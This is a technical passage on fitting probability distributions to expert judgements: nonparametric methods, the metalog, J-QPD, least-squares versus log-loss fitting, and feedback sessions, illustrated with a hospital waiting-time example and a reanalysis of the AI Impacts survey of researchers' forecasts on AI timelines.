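In 2007, Oakley and O'Hagan proposed treating the expert's density as an unknown function and her judgements as data about it. The facilitator starts with a rough idea of the density's shape and updates it using the expert's judgements. The result is a set of plausible densities, whose spread shows how much a few judgements leave undetermined.

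The rough idea takes the form of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. It treats the heights of the unknown density f at any set of points as jointly normal. Oakley and O'Hagan centre it on a normal density g, whose mean and variance v are themselves uncertain. The covariance between the heights at two points x and y is

σ² · g(x) · g(y) · exp(−(x − y)² / (2vb))

The exponential makes heights at neighbouring points similar, so the curves are smooth, and b controls how smooth. σ controls how much f can differ from g. If σ is 0.3, the standard deviation of f's height at any point is 30% of g's height there.

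The expert's judgements are areas under the density f. Since an area is a sum of many small strips, it is jointly normal with the heights of f, and a standard formula updates the heights once the areas are known. The analyst then simulates many curves from the updated process. Each curve should match the expert's probabilities, but the curves differ between and beyond her points. Their average can serve as the distribution, and the spread around it shows where her judgements left the shape uncertain.

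This is an advantage over a least-squares fit, which gives a single curve with no indication of how many others would have been adequate. The method can also allow for imprecise judgements, which Gosling's example shows to be important. However, curves simulated from a Gaussian process can dip below zero, and a density cannot be negative. The analyst has to discard any curve that does, which can mean discarding most of them.

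A worse problem is that the original version tends to understate uncertainty about the tails, where the analyst most needs to know it. Under the covariance formula, uncertainty about the density scales with g, so far from the centre, where g is almost zero, an uncertainty of 30% of g is also almost zero. At 5 in Gosling's example, the Cauchy's density is more than 5,000 times the normal's, so under a process centred on the normal, a curve like the Cauchy would be practically impossible.

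Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007), in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, rebuilt the method around a Student-t density to allow for heavier tails. They also let the facilitator specify that the density is positive at chosen points, which leaves fewer curves to discard and saves much computing time. According to Colman, they treat every number of degrees of freedom from 0 to 40 as equally likely at the start. This puts three quarters of the probability above 10, where a Student-t is hard to distinguish from a normal. Three quartiles can do little to correct this, so the conclusion about the tail still comes largely from the facilitator.

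Colman's own version removes the waste by building each curve from small smooth pieces, so that every simulated curve is a valid distribution and passes through the expert's quantiles. But he assumes the quantity has a lowest and a highest possible value, so the method needs limits an expert may be unable to give.

Other approaches have the same difficulty. Some authors, notably Jaynes, recommend the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the least information to what the expert said. Given quantiles and two limits, this distribution spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring points. For the waiting time, an upper limit of 120 days would put the 99% quantile at about 117 days, and a limit of 365 days would put it at about 352. Without an upper limit, no such distribution exists. Colman also doubts that experts would accept the abrupt drop to zero at each end.

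*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* notes that recent work uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks trained to transform a simple distribution into a complicated one. In an example by Bockting and Bürkner, the network starts from a joint normal distribution for the parameters and transforms it in three stages. This is useful when the parameters depend on one another in ways no standard family describes. For one quantity and three quartiles, using a flow would only mean choosing a network instead of a family, and the expert could no longer discuss the choice.

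None of these methods can recover a tail that the expert never described. They are most useful for showing a client how wide the range of possible answers is. For routine work, fitting several standard families gives a rougher idea of that range with almost no effort.

### Is a convenient family good enough?

Few researchers seem to give this warning. Of the 41 publications on clinical trials covered in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, only one reported comparing several distributions, although SHELF recommends doing so. Unless the family had been fixed in advance, very few explained how the curve was fitted.

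Actual practice may be somewhat better than this. Over half the publications used some version of SHELF, whose software compares families automatically, so some teams may have seen a comparison without reporting it. The review also left out studies of cost-effectiveness and long-term survival, where people may take more care over the tails. Even so, a reader of a typical trial paper cannot tell whether another family would have changed the result.

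This habit is defensible. Experts can't state probabilities to within a few percentage points, so an elaborate curve may only be describing noise. A normal or a beta is easy to explain and often makes the later calculations much simpler. If the trial then collects data from hundreds of patients, the exact shape of the prior will rarely matter. In one example in SHELF's introductory guide, an expert gives quartiles of 30%, 35% and 50% for a candidate's share of the vote, and the guide suggests that any of the fitted distributions would probably be adequate.

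Whether the choice of family matters depends on how the distribution will be used, and an analyst can test this with a sensitivity check. She fits several families, drops any that conflict with the expert's judgements or with known limits on the quantity, and runs the client's model with each of the rest. If the decision stays the same, she can keep the convenient family and report the check.

Suppose the hospital would also pay for emergency cover if the chance of a wait over 100 days were more than 3%. We can exclude the normal and the Student-t because they allow negative waits. The hospital would not pay under the gamma, which gives 2.0%, but it would under the log-normal (4.3%) or the log-t (7.3%). The defence fails here because the choice of family changes the decision, although it held for the question about 60 days with the same expert and quartiles. Ranking the families by fit does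 not rule out the gamma, since its quartiles are close enough to the expert's that she might well accept them. The hospital needs her judgement about waits over 100 days, or it could ask whether emergency cover is cheap enough to buy in any case.

The families in the check have to differ in the feature that matters. Colman's work with Rainey included a check that was less demanding than it looks. One quantity Rainey judged was the 10-year wave, the height with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded in any year. He put it between 13 and 19 metres, with a third of his probability below 15.5 and a third above 16.5. Colman fitted a density made of straight lines that stopped at 13 and 19, and then a normal distribution with no limits. Updating each with measurements from a buoy gave him estimates of 13.4 and 13.2 metres, and his forecasts for much rarer waves were also very similar.

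Colman finds this agreement somewhat reassuring. But both distributions had thin tails or none, and the data had pulled the estimate a long way from Rainey's central value of 16 metres. The normal distribution fitted to his judgements put the chance of a value as low as 13.2 metres below 1%. This is the case Gosling describes, where the data are far from what the expert expected. A fat-tailed prior such as a Student-t could have behaved quite differently here, probably giving the buoy more influence and Rainey less.

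For this kind of work, Colman recommends comparing broad options, such as a light tail and a heavy one, rather than examining every possible prior. This is sensible advice for most elicitations. Comparing just a gamma and a log-t would have exposed the hospital's problem, whereas ten thin-tailed families might all have given similar results and left it hidden.

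## When the fitted curve misses the stated points

A misfit is a difference between what an expert stated and what the fitted distribution gives at the same point. The expert who gave quartiles of 20, 30 and 50 days put the probability of a wait of up to 30 days at 50%, but the normal distribution fitted by least squares gives 45%. Anyone who has her three quartiles can find that error without asking her anything more. Doubt about the tails is a different problem. She said nothing about waits of over 100 days, so a gamma and a log-t can differ there without contradicting her.

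How serious a misfit looks depends on the scale. The normal distribution is wrong by 5 percentage points at her median, or by 2.9 days if we compare its median with hers. We can also compare odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds go from 1 to about 0.8, which is a small change on any scale. Near 0 and 1, though, a small change in probability can be a large change in odds. Going from 90% to 99.9% is a change of less than 10 percentage points, but it raises the odds from 9 to 999.

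### A survey whose respondents never saw their curves

The best-documented case of misfit comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research group AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will reach various milestones. The first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), each gave three points on a CDF, and the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points by least squares, then averaged the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents and used the same kind of fit.

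One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it was feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts needed full curves to combine the two kinds of answer, because they could not directly average a number of years with a probability.

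Respondents filled in an online form, which took about 16 minutes, without a facilitator. A facilitator who heard an expert give a lower probability for 20 years than for 10 would ask what she meant. The analysts of the 2023 round could only discard such answers, and they discarded 555 of them. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents never saw the distributions that the analysts fitted to their answers.

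The 2023 round produced a forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. These figures reflect what researchers thought three years ago. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Such forecasting errors are separate from misfit, where a published curve doesn't show what the respondents believed. A curve can have either problem.

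### Why a least-squares curve can miss one point badly

Adamczewski compared the fitted curves of the 2023 round with the answers they were fitted to. Among respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities, the typical fit was acceptable, but roughly the worst 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution put the chance at just over 99.98%. This multiplied the odds by 777, from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

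In the worst cases he shows, the gamma passed through the 50% point and either the 10% or the 90% point, but missed the remaining one completely.

This pattern follows from minimising squared error. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a curve that is too high at the 90% point can be wrong there by at most 0.1, which adds at most 0.01 to the sum of squares. This amount is about the same whether the curve approaches 1 ten years too early or a hundred. At the 50% point, a curve can be wrong by up to 0.5, which would add 0.25. When a gamma distribution cannot fit all three points, the fit with the smallest sum of squares often misses an outer one.

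Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 150 years. She thinks the milestone will probably come soon, but that it could take a very long time if it doesn't. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 4.5 and a scale of 4.8 years passes almost exactly through her first two points, but it reaches 90% at 35 years and is practically at 100% by 150. The squared gaps between this curve and her three points sum to 0.010. A gamma closer to her third point, giving 17%, 32% and 94%, has a sum of 0.040. The first curve is therefore the better fit by least squares, even though it leaves out the long delay she thought possible.

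A fitted curve can fail to reflect an answer of "never" in the same way. Some respondents wrote that the probability would never reach 90%, and the analysts entered this as 100 million years. If such a person also gave 10% within 30 years and 50% within 100, the least-squares gamma would match those two points and reach 90% after about 240 years. Grace and colleagues report that their analysis was insensitive to the number they used for "never". This is limited reassurance, because we would also expect it if the point had little effect on the fits.

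### Log loss

Adamczewski recommends replacing squared error with log loss, also known as cross-entropy. If pᵢ is the probability the expert stated at the value xᵢ and F is the fitted CDF, the log loss is

L = −Σ [pᵢ · ln F(xᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · ln(1 − F(xᵢ))]

where Σ means adding up over all the points. Each point's contribution is smallest when F(xᵢ) equals pᵢ. If the expert said 90% and the curve approaches 100%, then 1 − F(xᵢ) approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the loss grows without limit. There is no longer a maximum price for missing an outer point.

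For a stated 90%, a fitted 80% and a fitted 99.98% are almost equally bad under squared error, because each is about 10 points away. Under log loss, the excess over the lowest possible loss is about 15 times as large for 99.98% as for 80%. For the respondent with the long delay, the compromise therefore does much better under log loss than the gamma through her first two points. Its loss exceeds the lowest possible by only 0.11, compared with about 1.8 for the gamma.

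When the gaps are small, log loss behaves much like a weighted least-squares fit in which each squared gap is divided by 2·pᵢ·(1 − pᵢ). A gap at the 90% point counts 2.8 times as much as an equal gap at the median, while one at a quartile counts only a third more. An analyst who works with quartiles, as SHELF usually does, therefore has much less to gain from changing the loss than one who works with 10% and 90% quantiles.

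Giving the outer points extra weight is risky because people judge those points worst, and log loss is very sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%. Still, asking for a 90% year is useless if the analyst then ignores the answer when fitting the curve.

Log loss doesn't remove the misfit either, because a gamma distribution has only two parameters. In the example, the compromise curve is still wrong by 18 points at the median, and a respondent who saw both curves might reasonably reject both.

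### Why the combined forecast hardly moved

After finding these poor fits, Adamczewski recalculated the survey's combined forecast using log loss instead of squared error, and the curve hardly changed. He then replaced the gamma with distributions that passed through every respondent's three points, which had a barely larger effect. Using the Weibull or the generalised gamma also made little difference.

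He says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small, though he suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. Averaging probably explains much of the rest. More than 1,700 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, so one curve that is 10 points too high in a given year raises that year's average by less than a hundredth of a point. Even if 15% of the curves were 10 points too high in the same year, the average would rise by only 1.5 points, and in practice some curves will be too high and others too low.

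This finding largely rules out the possibility that the gamma distribution distorted the survey's headline numbers, so the 777-fold error is not a reason to distrust the 2047 date.

The finding is a much weaker justification for accepting a poor fit in an ordinary elicitation, where there are few curves to average. On a panel of five with equal weights, a 10-point error in one expert's curve moves the result by 2 points. When a SHELF group agrees on a single distribution, there is no averaging to reduce the error. The individual curves from the survey are also unsafe to use alone, although the published graphs include a sample of them to show how widely respondents differed.

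The result also depends on how the analysts combined the curves. Changing a forecast from 99% to 99.98% barely affects an average of probabilities. Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of the odds instead, which responds strongly to extreme values. In Adamczewski's example, averaging forecasts of 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, and averaging 0.1% and 10% gives 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. He could not use this method on the survey, because in nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. This was partly because many respondents had typed 0% or 100% themselves, but fitting a gamma that turns 90% into 99.98% makes the problem worse.

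Finally, nobody could have known that the misfit was harmless until somebody checked. The survey had been running for eight years by then.

### What moved the forecast more

The wording of the question affected the forecasts far more than the curve did. In 2023, the combined fitted curves reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 17 years when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and at 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues found that giving respondents the years produced later forecasts in every round.

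This gap is just as wide in the raw answers, so the fitting did not create it, and a curve that matched the answers more closely would not remove it. Among respondents asked for a number of years, the median answer for the 50% point was 20 years. Among those asked for the probability within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. People were assigned to the two versions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

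The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation, which sounds much like doing every task. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2116 for occupations and by 2047 for tasks. People who answered about occupations had also first considered several specific jobs, so the questions differed in more than wording, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain by differences in belief. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects make even the combined answers an unreliable guide.

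Adamczewski's preferred analysis merges tasks with occupations and takes the median of the individual curves in each year instead of the mean. This gives a 50% date of 2073. He says the switch to the median has a large effect on the numbers, but he has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He has high confidence in his switch to curves that match the answers, which had a minimal effect. An analyst with limited time should therefore examine the questions and how the curves are combined before refining the fits, at least in a survey this large.

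AI Impacts seems to have taken the criticism seriously. It announced the reanalysis on its blog in December 2024, and Adamczewski says it plans to use his code for future rounds. The journal article by Grace and colleagues, published ten months later, still fits gamma distributions and averages them, but it covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which are easier to compare when the method stays the same. A fourth round took place in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described its questions as almost identical to earlier ones and its results as "coming soon", so the public could not yet see whether the fitting had changed.

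### The metalog

Adamczewski avoided misfit by designing his own curves, which he calls flexible distributions. Their mathematics is proprietary and the code relies on a paid service, so he has an interest in persuading people that gamma fits are inadequate. To his credit, he published the fitted curves and reported that they changed the forecast little. Analysts can also fit the stated points exactly with published formulas.

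A quantile-parameterized distribution takes its parameters directly from the elicited quantiles, so its curve passes through them. Most such distributions start from a quantile function Q(u), which gives the quantile for each probability u. Any formula for Q is valid as long as Q never decreases as u increases.

The metalog, which Keelin (2016) introduced in *The Metalog Distributions*, builds on the logistic distribution, a symmetric curve slightly heavier in the tails than the normal. The logistic's quantile function is

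Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ · ln(u/(1 − u))

where a₁ sets the centre and a₂ the spread. Keelin let the centre and spread vary with u, which adds further terms to the formula. With one extra term, it becomes

Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ · ln(u/(1 − u)) + a₃ · (u − 0.5) · ln(u/(1 − u))

The third term is positive on both sides of the median, so a positive a₃ pulls in the left side of the distribution and stretches the right.

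To fit this to quartiles of 20, 30 and 50 days, we put in u = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The logarithm is −1.0986 at the lower quartile, 0 at the median and 1.0986 at the upper quartile, which gives

20 = a₁ − 1.0986·a₂ + 0.2747·a₃

30 = a₁

50 = a₁ + 1.0986·a₂ + 0.2747·a₃

Adding the first and third equations gives 70 = 60 + 0.5493·a₃, so a₃ = 18.20. Subtracting the first from the third gives 30 = 2.1972·a₂, so a₂ = 13.65. With these values and a₁ = 30, the curve passes through all three quartiles. Solving the equations directly required no search, starting guess or choice of loss function.

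The analyst still has to check that the result is a distribution. A three-term metalog is feasible, meaning that Q always rises, only if a₂ is positive and a₃ is between about −1.667 and 1.667 times a₂. Here a₃/a₂ is 1.333, so the curve is feasible. The limit on a₃ means that one quartile can be up to about 2.4 times as far from the median as the other.

The waiting-time expert's quartiles are not far from this limit. If she had given an upper quartile of 55 days, it would have been 2.5 times as far from the median as the lower quartile. The formula would then give a 5% quantile of 19.3 days and a 12% quantile of 18.9, which is impossible because quantiles cannot fall as the probability rises. Analytica's *UncertainLMH distribution*, a help page for a commercial modelling program, recommends another method by default for this reason. Analytica also reports that this reversal is a common problem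 in the tails when fitting longer metalogs, and its own version adds a constraint to prevent it. The constrained curve may again miss some of the stated points.

The feasible curve has no lower limit, so it still gives about a 0.14% chance to waits of less than zero. That is much less than the 8% under the least-squares normal, and it would rarely matter in practice. An analyst who wants to exclude negative waits can fit the metalog to the logarithms of the quartiles and convert back, which sets a lower limit of zero. This also changes the upper tail, raising the chance of a wait over 100 days from 4.0% to 8.2%.

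With more elicited points, the analyst can add more terms. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, report that 10 to 15 terms are enough for a distribution of almost any shape, though the conditions for feasibility become harder to check with each added term. Few experts could supply that many useful judgements, so metalogs with many terms are better suited to large sets of measurements.

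### J-QPD and its relatives

In *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2017), Hadlock and Bickel describe J-QPD, an alternative they designed that needs no feasibility check. It matches any three quantiles placed symmetrically around the median, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and the limits that the analyst specifies. One version has only a lower limit, and the other has both a lower and an upper limit.

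The version with a lower limit l has the quantile function

Q(u) = l + θ · exp{λ · sinh[arsinh(δ·z) + arsinh(n·δ·c)]}

Here z is the standard normal quantile for u, and c is the value of z at the upper elicited quantile (0.6745 for quartiles). The function sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, and arsinh is its inverse. n is 1 if the logarithms of the expert's values, measured from the limit, are skewed to the right and −1 if they are skewed to the left. If they are symmetric, the distribution is a log-normal. Direct formulas give the other three numbers.

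For the waiting time with a lower limit of 0, n is 1, θ is 20, λ is 0.771 and δ is 0.780. At the lower quartile, z is −0.6745, so the two terms in the square brackets cancel and the formula gives 20 days. At the median, the first term is zero and the formula reduces to 20·exp(λ·δ·c), which is 30 days. At the upper quartile, the two terms are equal and the formula gives 50 days.

An older relative, the Myerson distribution, shows how an exact fit can introduce a claim that the expert never made. It is a shifted log-normal whose three parameters come from the quartiles. For 20, 30 and 50 days its formula reduces to

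Q(u) = 10 + 20 · 2^(z/0.6745)

This matches the quartiles but gives zero probability to waits under 10 days. Entering 10 as the lower limit for a log-normal in SHELF produces the same curve. In SHELF the analyst had to choose that limit, but here the formula sets it, even though nobody decided that shorter waits are impossible.

All five curves below pass exactly through 20, 30 and 50 days.

| Distribution | Limits | Chance of over 100 days | 99% quantile |
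|---|---|---|---|
| Three-term metalog | None | 4.0% | 134 days |
| Metalog on logarithms | 0 | 8.2% | 314 days |
| J-QPD | 0 | 7.2% | 225 days |
| J-QPD | 0 and 365 | 9.1% | 306 days |
| Myerson | 10 (set by the formula) | 7.2% | 228 days |

Removing the misfit has clearly not determined the shape of the tail. The limits also affect the curve's shape between them. Setting an upper limit of one year in J-QPD makes a wait of over 100 days more likely, because the curve needs a different shape to meet the same three quartiles.

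Perepolkin and colleagues review these distributions and suggest how to choose among them. If the expert has given a symmetric set of three quantiles, the analyst can choose by the limits on the quantity and then by how heavy the tails should be. If the expert later gives a 99% quantile further out than the curve's, the analyst can switch to a similar distribution with heavier tails, which will probably come closer to the new judgement without matching it exactly. If the quantiles are not symmetric, or there are more than three, the metalog is the only suitable distribution in their review with an explicit formula for the quantiles.

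One example is an EFSA elicitation about the share of fruit infested with an insect pest, which produced five quantiles. EFSA had fitted a beta distribution, which only approximated them. J-QPD matched three of the five exactly and approximated the other two, because it is exact only at the points the analyst puts into the formula.

These rules also indicate what the AI survey could have used. Adamczewski writes that he knows of no ordinary three-parameter distribution that can match any three points, but J-QPD could have matched the answers from half the respondents. They gave years for 10%, 50% and 90%, which are symmetric, and the milestone could not arrive before the survey, so J-QPD with a lower limit of zero would match any three different positive answers. It would not work for the other half, who chose the probabilities themselves and could give asymmetric ones such as 10%, 30% and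 50%. For them the published option is the metalog, which would not always be feasible.

### Whether an exact fit copies the expert's imprecision

An expert who says 30 days might as easily have said 29 or 32, so fitting a curve exactly through 30 treats a rough judgement as a precise one. On this view, a small misfit does no harm and may even help, because fitting a smooth distribution from a standard family averages out some of the noise in the expert's numbers.

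We can test this by changing the waiting-time expert's median from 30 to 32 days and leaving her quartiles at 20 and 50. Under the log-normal fitted earlier, the cumulative probabilities at 30 and 32 days differ by less than 4 percentage points, which is about the smallest difference most people can judge.

| Chance of over 100 days | Median of 30 | Median of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares log-normal | 4.3% | 4.6% |
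| Three-term metalog | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| J-QPD with a lower limit of 0 | 7.2% | 3.7% |

The log-normal hardly changes, while the chance under J-QPD falls by half. Both exact methods set the skew from the median's position between the quartiles and extend it into the tail, so a two-day change in the median makes a large difference beyond 100 days. Moving the median the other way, to 28, would make the three-term metalog infeasible.

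In the earlier example, the hospital would pay for emergency cover if the chance of a wait over 100 days was more than 3%. Under the metalog, it would pay if the expert said 30 but not if she said 32. The objection is therefore right about tails. An exact fit should not give anyone more confidence in a probability far from the elicited points.

But the log-normal is stable because it has only two adjustable parameters, so a third stated value can't change it much. Its stability doesn't reflect better knowledge of the tail. If the expert's belief isn't log-normal, the fitted curve will be wrong by a similar amount whichever median she gives. Keelin reports that the metalog helped with a real decision that common methods would have got wrong. However, those methods replace a distribution with a few discrete values, so his example doesn't show that an exact fit is better than a least-squares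 one.

The objection is also weaker when the misfit is large. Imprecision can explain the gap between 48% and 50% at the waiting-time expert's median, so the log-normal is adequate for her, but it cannot explain a 90% date that moves from 150 years to 35. An analyst might set a tolerance before fitting, perhaps 3 percentage points at each quartile and a doubling of the odds at a 10% or 90% quantile. The simpler curve from a standard family is fine if it stays within that tolerance, but if no standard family does, an exact fit is better.

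The case for exact fits is stronger in a survey, because nobody can ask thousands of respondents whether they accept a misfit. A curve that passes through their answers at least avoids contradicting them. The analyst should still look for infeasible curves and for answers that look like typing errors, since an exact fit will reproduce the errors too.

Perepolkin, Goodrich and Sahlin (2023), in *Hybrid elicitation and quantile-parametrized likelihood*, represent the imprecision instead of ignoring it or smoothing it away. They keep the expert's values fixed but treat the probabilities attached to them as uncertain. They designed the method for quantities that vary, such as patients' waiting times. An expert might say that about a quarter of patients wait less than 20 days, but that the true share could be 20% or 30%. The method describes this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which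 gives probabilities to different ways of dividing a whole, and draws a metalog through each possible set of points. This produces a collection of curves that data can later narrow down.

This requires extra judgements from the expert, which many projects will not have time for. A quicker version is to move each stated quantile up and down by as much as the expert says she could accept, refit the curve each time, and see whether the client's decision changes, as the hospital's decision does.

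## Showing experts what the fitted distribution implies

In elicitation, feedback means showing experts what the fitted distribution implies, so that they can accept it or revise their judgements. Gosling describes it as a separate stage, in which the facilitator shows the expert a consequence of the fitted curve, such as its tertiles, and asks whether she wants to change her original judgements or add new ones.

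"Feedback" can also mean telling experts whether their answers were right. This can teach them that their ranges are too narrow, but it requires questions with known answers, so it belongs in training. In Delphi and IDEA, feedback usually means showing experts their colleagues' estimates between rounds. Those estimates are new information about the quantity and may be a good reason to revise a judgement, whereas a fitted curve adds no such information. If an expert revises a judgement after seeing the curve, either the curve or her first answer misrepresented what she believed.

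### Why it has to happen during the session

When an expert gives only a few points, the software determines much of the fitted curve, and no calculation can show whether the expert agrees with what it added. In the waiting-time example, the fitted gamma distribution gives a 2% chance of a wait over 100 days, and the log-t gives 7%. Only the expert can say which is nearer to what she thinks, and her answer is useful only if she sees the curve while she can still change it.

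If an analyst sends her the curve a week later, she may have forgotten some of the reasons for her numbers, and a group would have to meet again to change a judgement it had agreed on. The respondents to the AI survey had no chance to object to their curves, whereas the Horizon 2035 group could knowingly accept the lower limit of its curve. Software makes it easy to show experts the curve during the session. In MATCH, which the University of Nottingham hosts, one button leads to both the fit and the feedback.

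This argument assumes that the expert already has a belief about the tail to compare with the curve. She may not, because people often form a judgement only when asked for one. If she first thinks about 100-day waits when the facilitator shows her a figure for them, her agreement is weaker evidence than a number she offered herself. Her agreement is still better than letting the tail depend only on the analyst's choice of distribution family, which reflects no knowledge of waiting times.

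When a formula combines the experts' distributions, each expert can check only her own curve, so the checking has to come before the pooling.

### Feedback on a leadership election

An election example in SHELF's introductory guide shows how a facilitator can use feedback. The experts' agreed quartiles for a candidate's share of the vote are 25%, 30% and 40%. The guide favours the beta distribution over the log-t, which is easy to defend because the log-t gives about a 1.6% chance that the share exceeds 100%.

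SHELF's feedback function reports any fitted quantile or probability the user requests, for every distribution family it has fitted. The guide gives two of the figures below for the beta distribution, 0.283 and 15.2%. The others follow from the same fit.

| | Experts stated | Fitted beta |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a share below 25% | 0.25 | 0.283 |
| Probability of a share below 30% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
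| Probability of a share below 40% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5% quantile | Nothing | 15.2% |
| 95% quantile | Nothing | 51% |
| Probability of an outright majority | Nothing | 0.06 |

The facilitator can deal with the misfit first. She might tell the experts that the fitted curve puts a 24% probability below their lower quartile instead of 25%, and ask whether they mind, though most people would not.

For the lower tail, the facilitator could ask whether a share below 15% seems more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of twenty. The chance of a majority is probably easier to judge, because people who follow an election will already have wondered whether the candidate could win outright.

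Suppose the experts reply that a majority is out of the question with five other candidates standing, and that their upper quartile of 40% was too high. They should then revise the quartile, because they no longer believe it. If they lower it to 36%, the probability of a majority under the refitted beta distribution falls from 6% to about 1%.

Alternatively, the experts might stand by their quartiles but say that the candidate has a loyal base, and that a share below 20% has only a 5% chance. The fitted beta gives it 14%. The facilitator should add this judgement as a fourth point, since the original three didn't capture it. Refitting a beta to all four points doesn't help much. The new curve still gives a share below 20% a chance of about 10%, and it now gives a share below 30% a chance of 44%, where the experts said 50%.

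When experts stand by all their judgements and the fitted curve cannot come close to matching them, the facilitator should use a different family of distributions. A four-term metalog passes through all four points. It also gives the candidate a 13% chance of a majority, more than twice the beta's figure, although the experts had objected only to what the beta implied about low shares. The facilitator therefore has to show them the new curve as well. The record should list the curves they rejected and why, so that readers do not suspect that someone tried families until one gave a convenient answer.

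### A translator who changed his judgements

Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, describe a session in which feedback changed the result. The expert, a translator, estimated how long he would take to translate a page of an English book on creative writing into Arabic. Times vary from page to page, so he had to express his uncertainty about both the mean time and the spread around it.

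The expert gave 30 and 40 minutes as the 5% and 95% quantiles for the mean. The facilitator fitted a normal distribution and told him that its 1% and 99% quantiles were 28 and 42 minutes, which he accepted. The facilitator also asked whether somebody with the same expertise might put the mean at 20 or 50 minutes, and he said this would surprise him.

For the spread, he supposed the mean was 35 minutes and judged what percentage of pages would take between 35 and 45 minutes. His 5% and 95% quantiles for this percentage were 33% and 40%. The facilitator converted these into a distribution for the variance and showed him two bell curves of page times, one for a low variance and one for a high one, which he also accepted.

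The facilitator then presented the same judgements differently, asking the translator to imagine a 100-page book and consider the fifth quickest page to translate. The software gave a 90% interval for the time that page would take, and the translator objected that the times were too long. He adjusted his inputs until the display satisfied him, changing them from 33% and 40% to 30% and 35%.

The paper gives the interval he objected to as 12 to 23 minutes, but those figures match his final judgements. Recalculating from his original judgements gives about 15 to 26 minutes, so the published interval looks like a mistake. The corrected interval makes his objection easier to understand, because his revision shortened the times.

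The expert had accepted the bell curves and then rejected the page times, although both came from the same judgements about spread. He may have noticed something in a concrete case that he missed in a picture. But the two displays were not quite equivalent, because the bell curves fixed the mean at 35 minutes while the page times allowed for his uncertainty about it.

His revision was also large. He had originally given only a 5% chance that the percentage was below 33%, and his final judgements made this more likely than not. He probably had no firm belief about the spread to begin with, so a different display might have led him to a different distribution. Alhussain and Oakley suggest that the process let him "take ownership" of the distribution, but they also say that he found the task hard and needed several practice elicitations first. They did not compare either version of his judgements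 with actual translation times.

### Checking the estimate and the uncertainty separately

The translator checked his mean before he moved on to the spread. In *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment*, Veen, Stoel and colleagues (2017) similarly separate the expert's estimate of a quantity from her uncertainty about that estimate, because they doubt that experts can reliably specify a whole distribution at once.

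1. The expert places digital counters on a grid, much as in the roulette method.
2. The software fits a skewed normal curve to the counters and displays it. The expert accepts the curve or moves her counters, and the software keeps only the mean.
3. The expert gives reasonable lower and upper bounds for that mean.
4. The software fits and displays a second skewed normal curve, which the expert accepts or corrects by changing her bounds.
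5. The analyst uses the second curve.

An expert who uses the roulette method still needs to see the fitted distribution, because the picture her counters form shows only what she put in. If she stacks them in two separate heaps, a skewed normal fitted to them will still have a single peak, and the analysis will use the fitted distribution.

The check in step 4 matters because the software determines how much probability lies between the expert's bounds. It fits the curve to 120 made-up values, of which 100 equal the expert's estimate and 10 equal each bound. If the bounds are equally far from the estimate, they are about 2.4 standard deviations from it, so the range contains nearly 99% of the probability. With 20 copies of each bound instead of 10, it would contain about 94%. The expert doesn't choose the number of copies, and can correct for its effect only after seeing the curve.

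Veen and colleagues tried the first two steps on nine university-educated adults. One version showed the fitted curve only after the person had placed 20 counters, while the other updated it with every counter. Of the seven people who used both versions, five preferred the constantly updated curve.

Four directors at a financial institution then used the full method to predict average turnover per professional. In the researchers' published, rescaled figures, the actual average was 2.29, and the directors estimated 2.35, 2.16, 2.15 and 1.97. The lowest estimate was almost three of that director's own standard deviations below the actual average. All four directors had approved their curves, so an expert can confirm that a curve represents her belief even when that belief is badly wrong. Because every director received feedback, we cannot tell from the study how much the feedback contributed.

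### Whether people do better with pictures

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, compared drawing a distribution with describing it in numbers. They recruited 619 people online, who watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past in a minute. They then predicted what another 100 numbers from the same source would look like. Some built a histogram by putting 100 virtual balls into ten bins. Others answered direct questions, such as what the value of the 11th or 90th ball would be if all 100 were lined up in order.

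| | Histogram | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in seven quantiles | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Quantiles exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Average content of 80% ranges | 82% | 48–65% |
| Change in average quantiles when the numbers came in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

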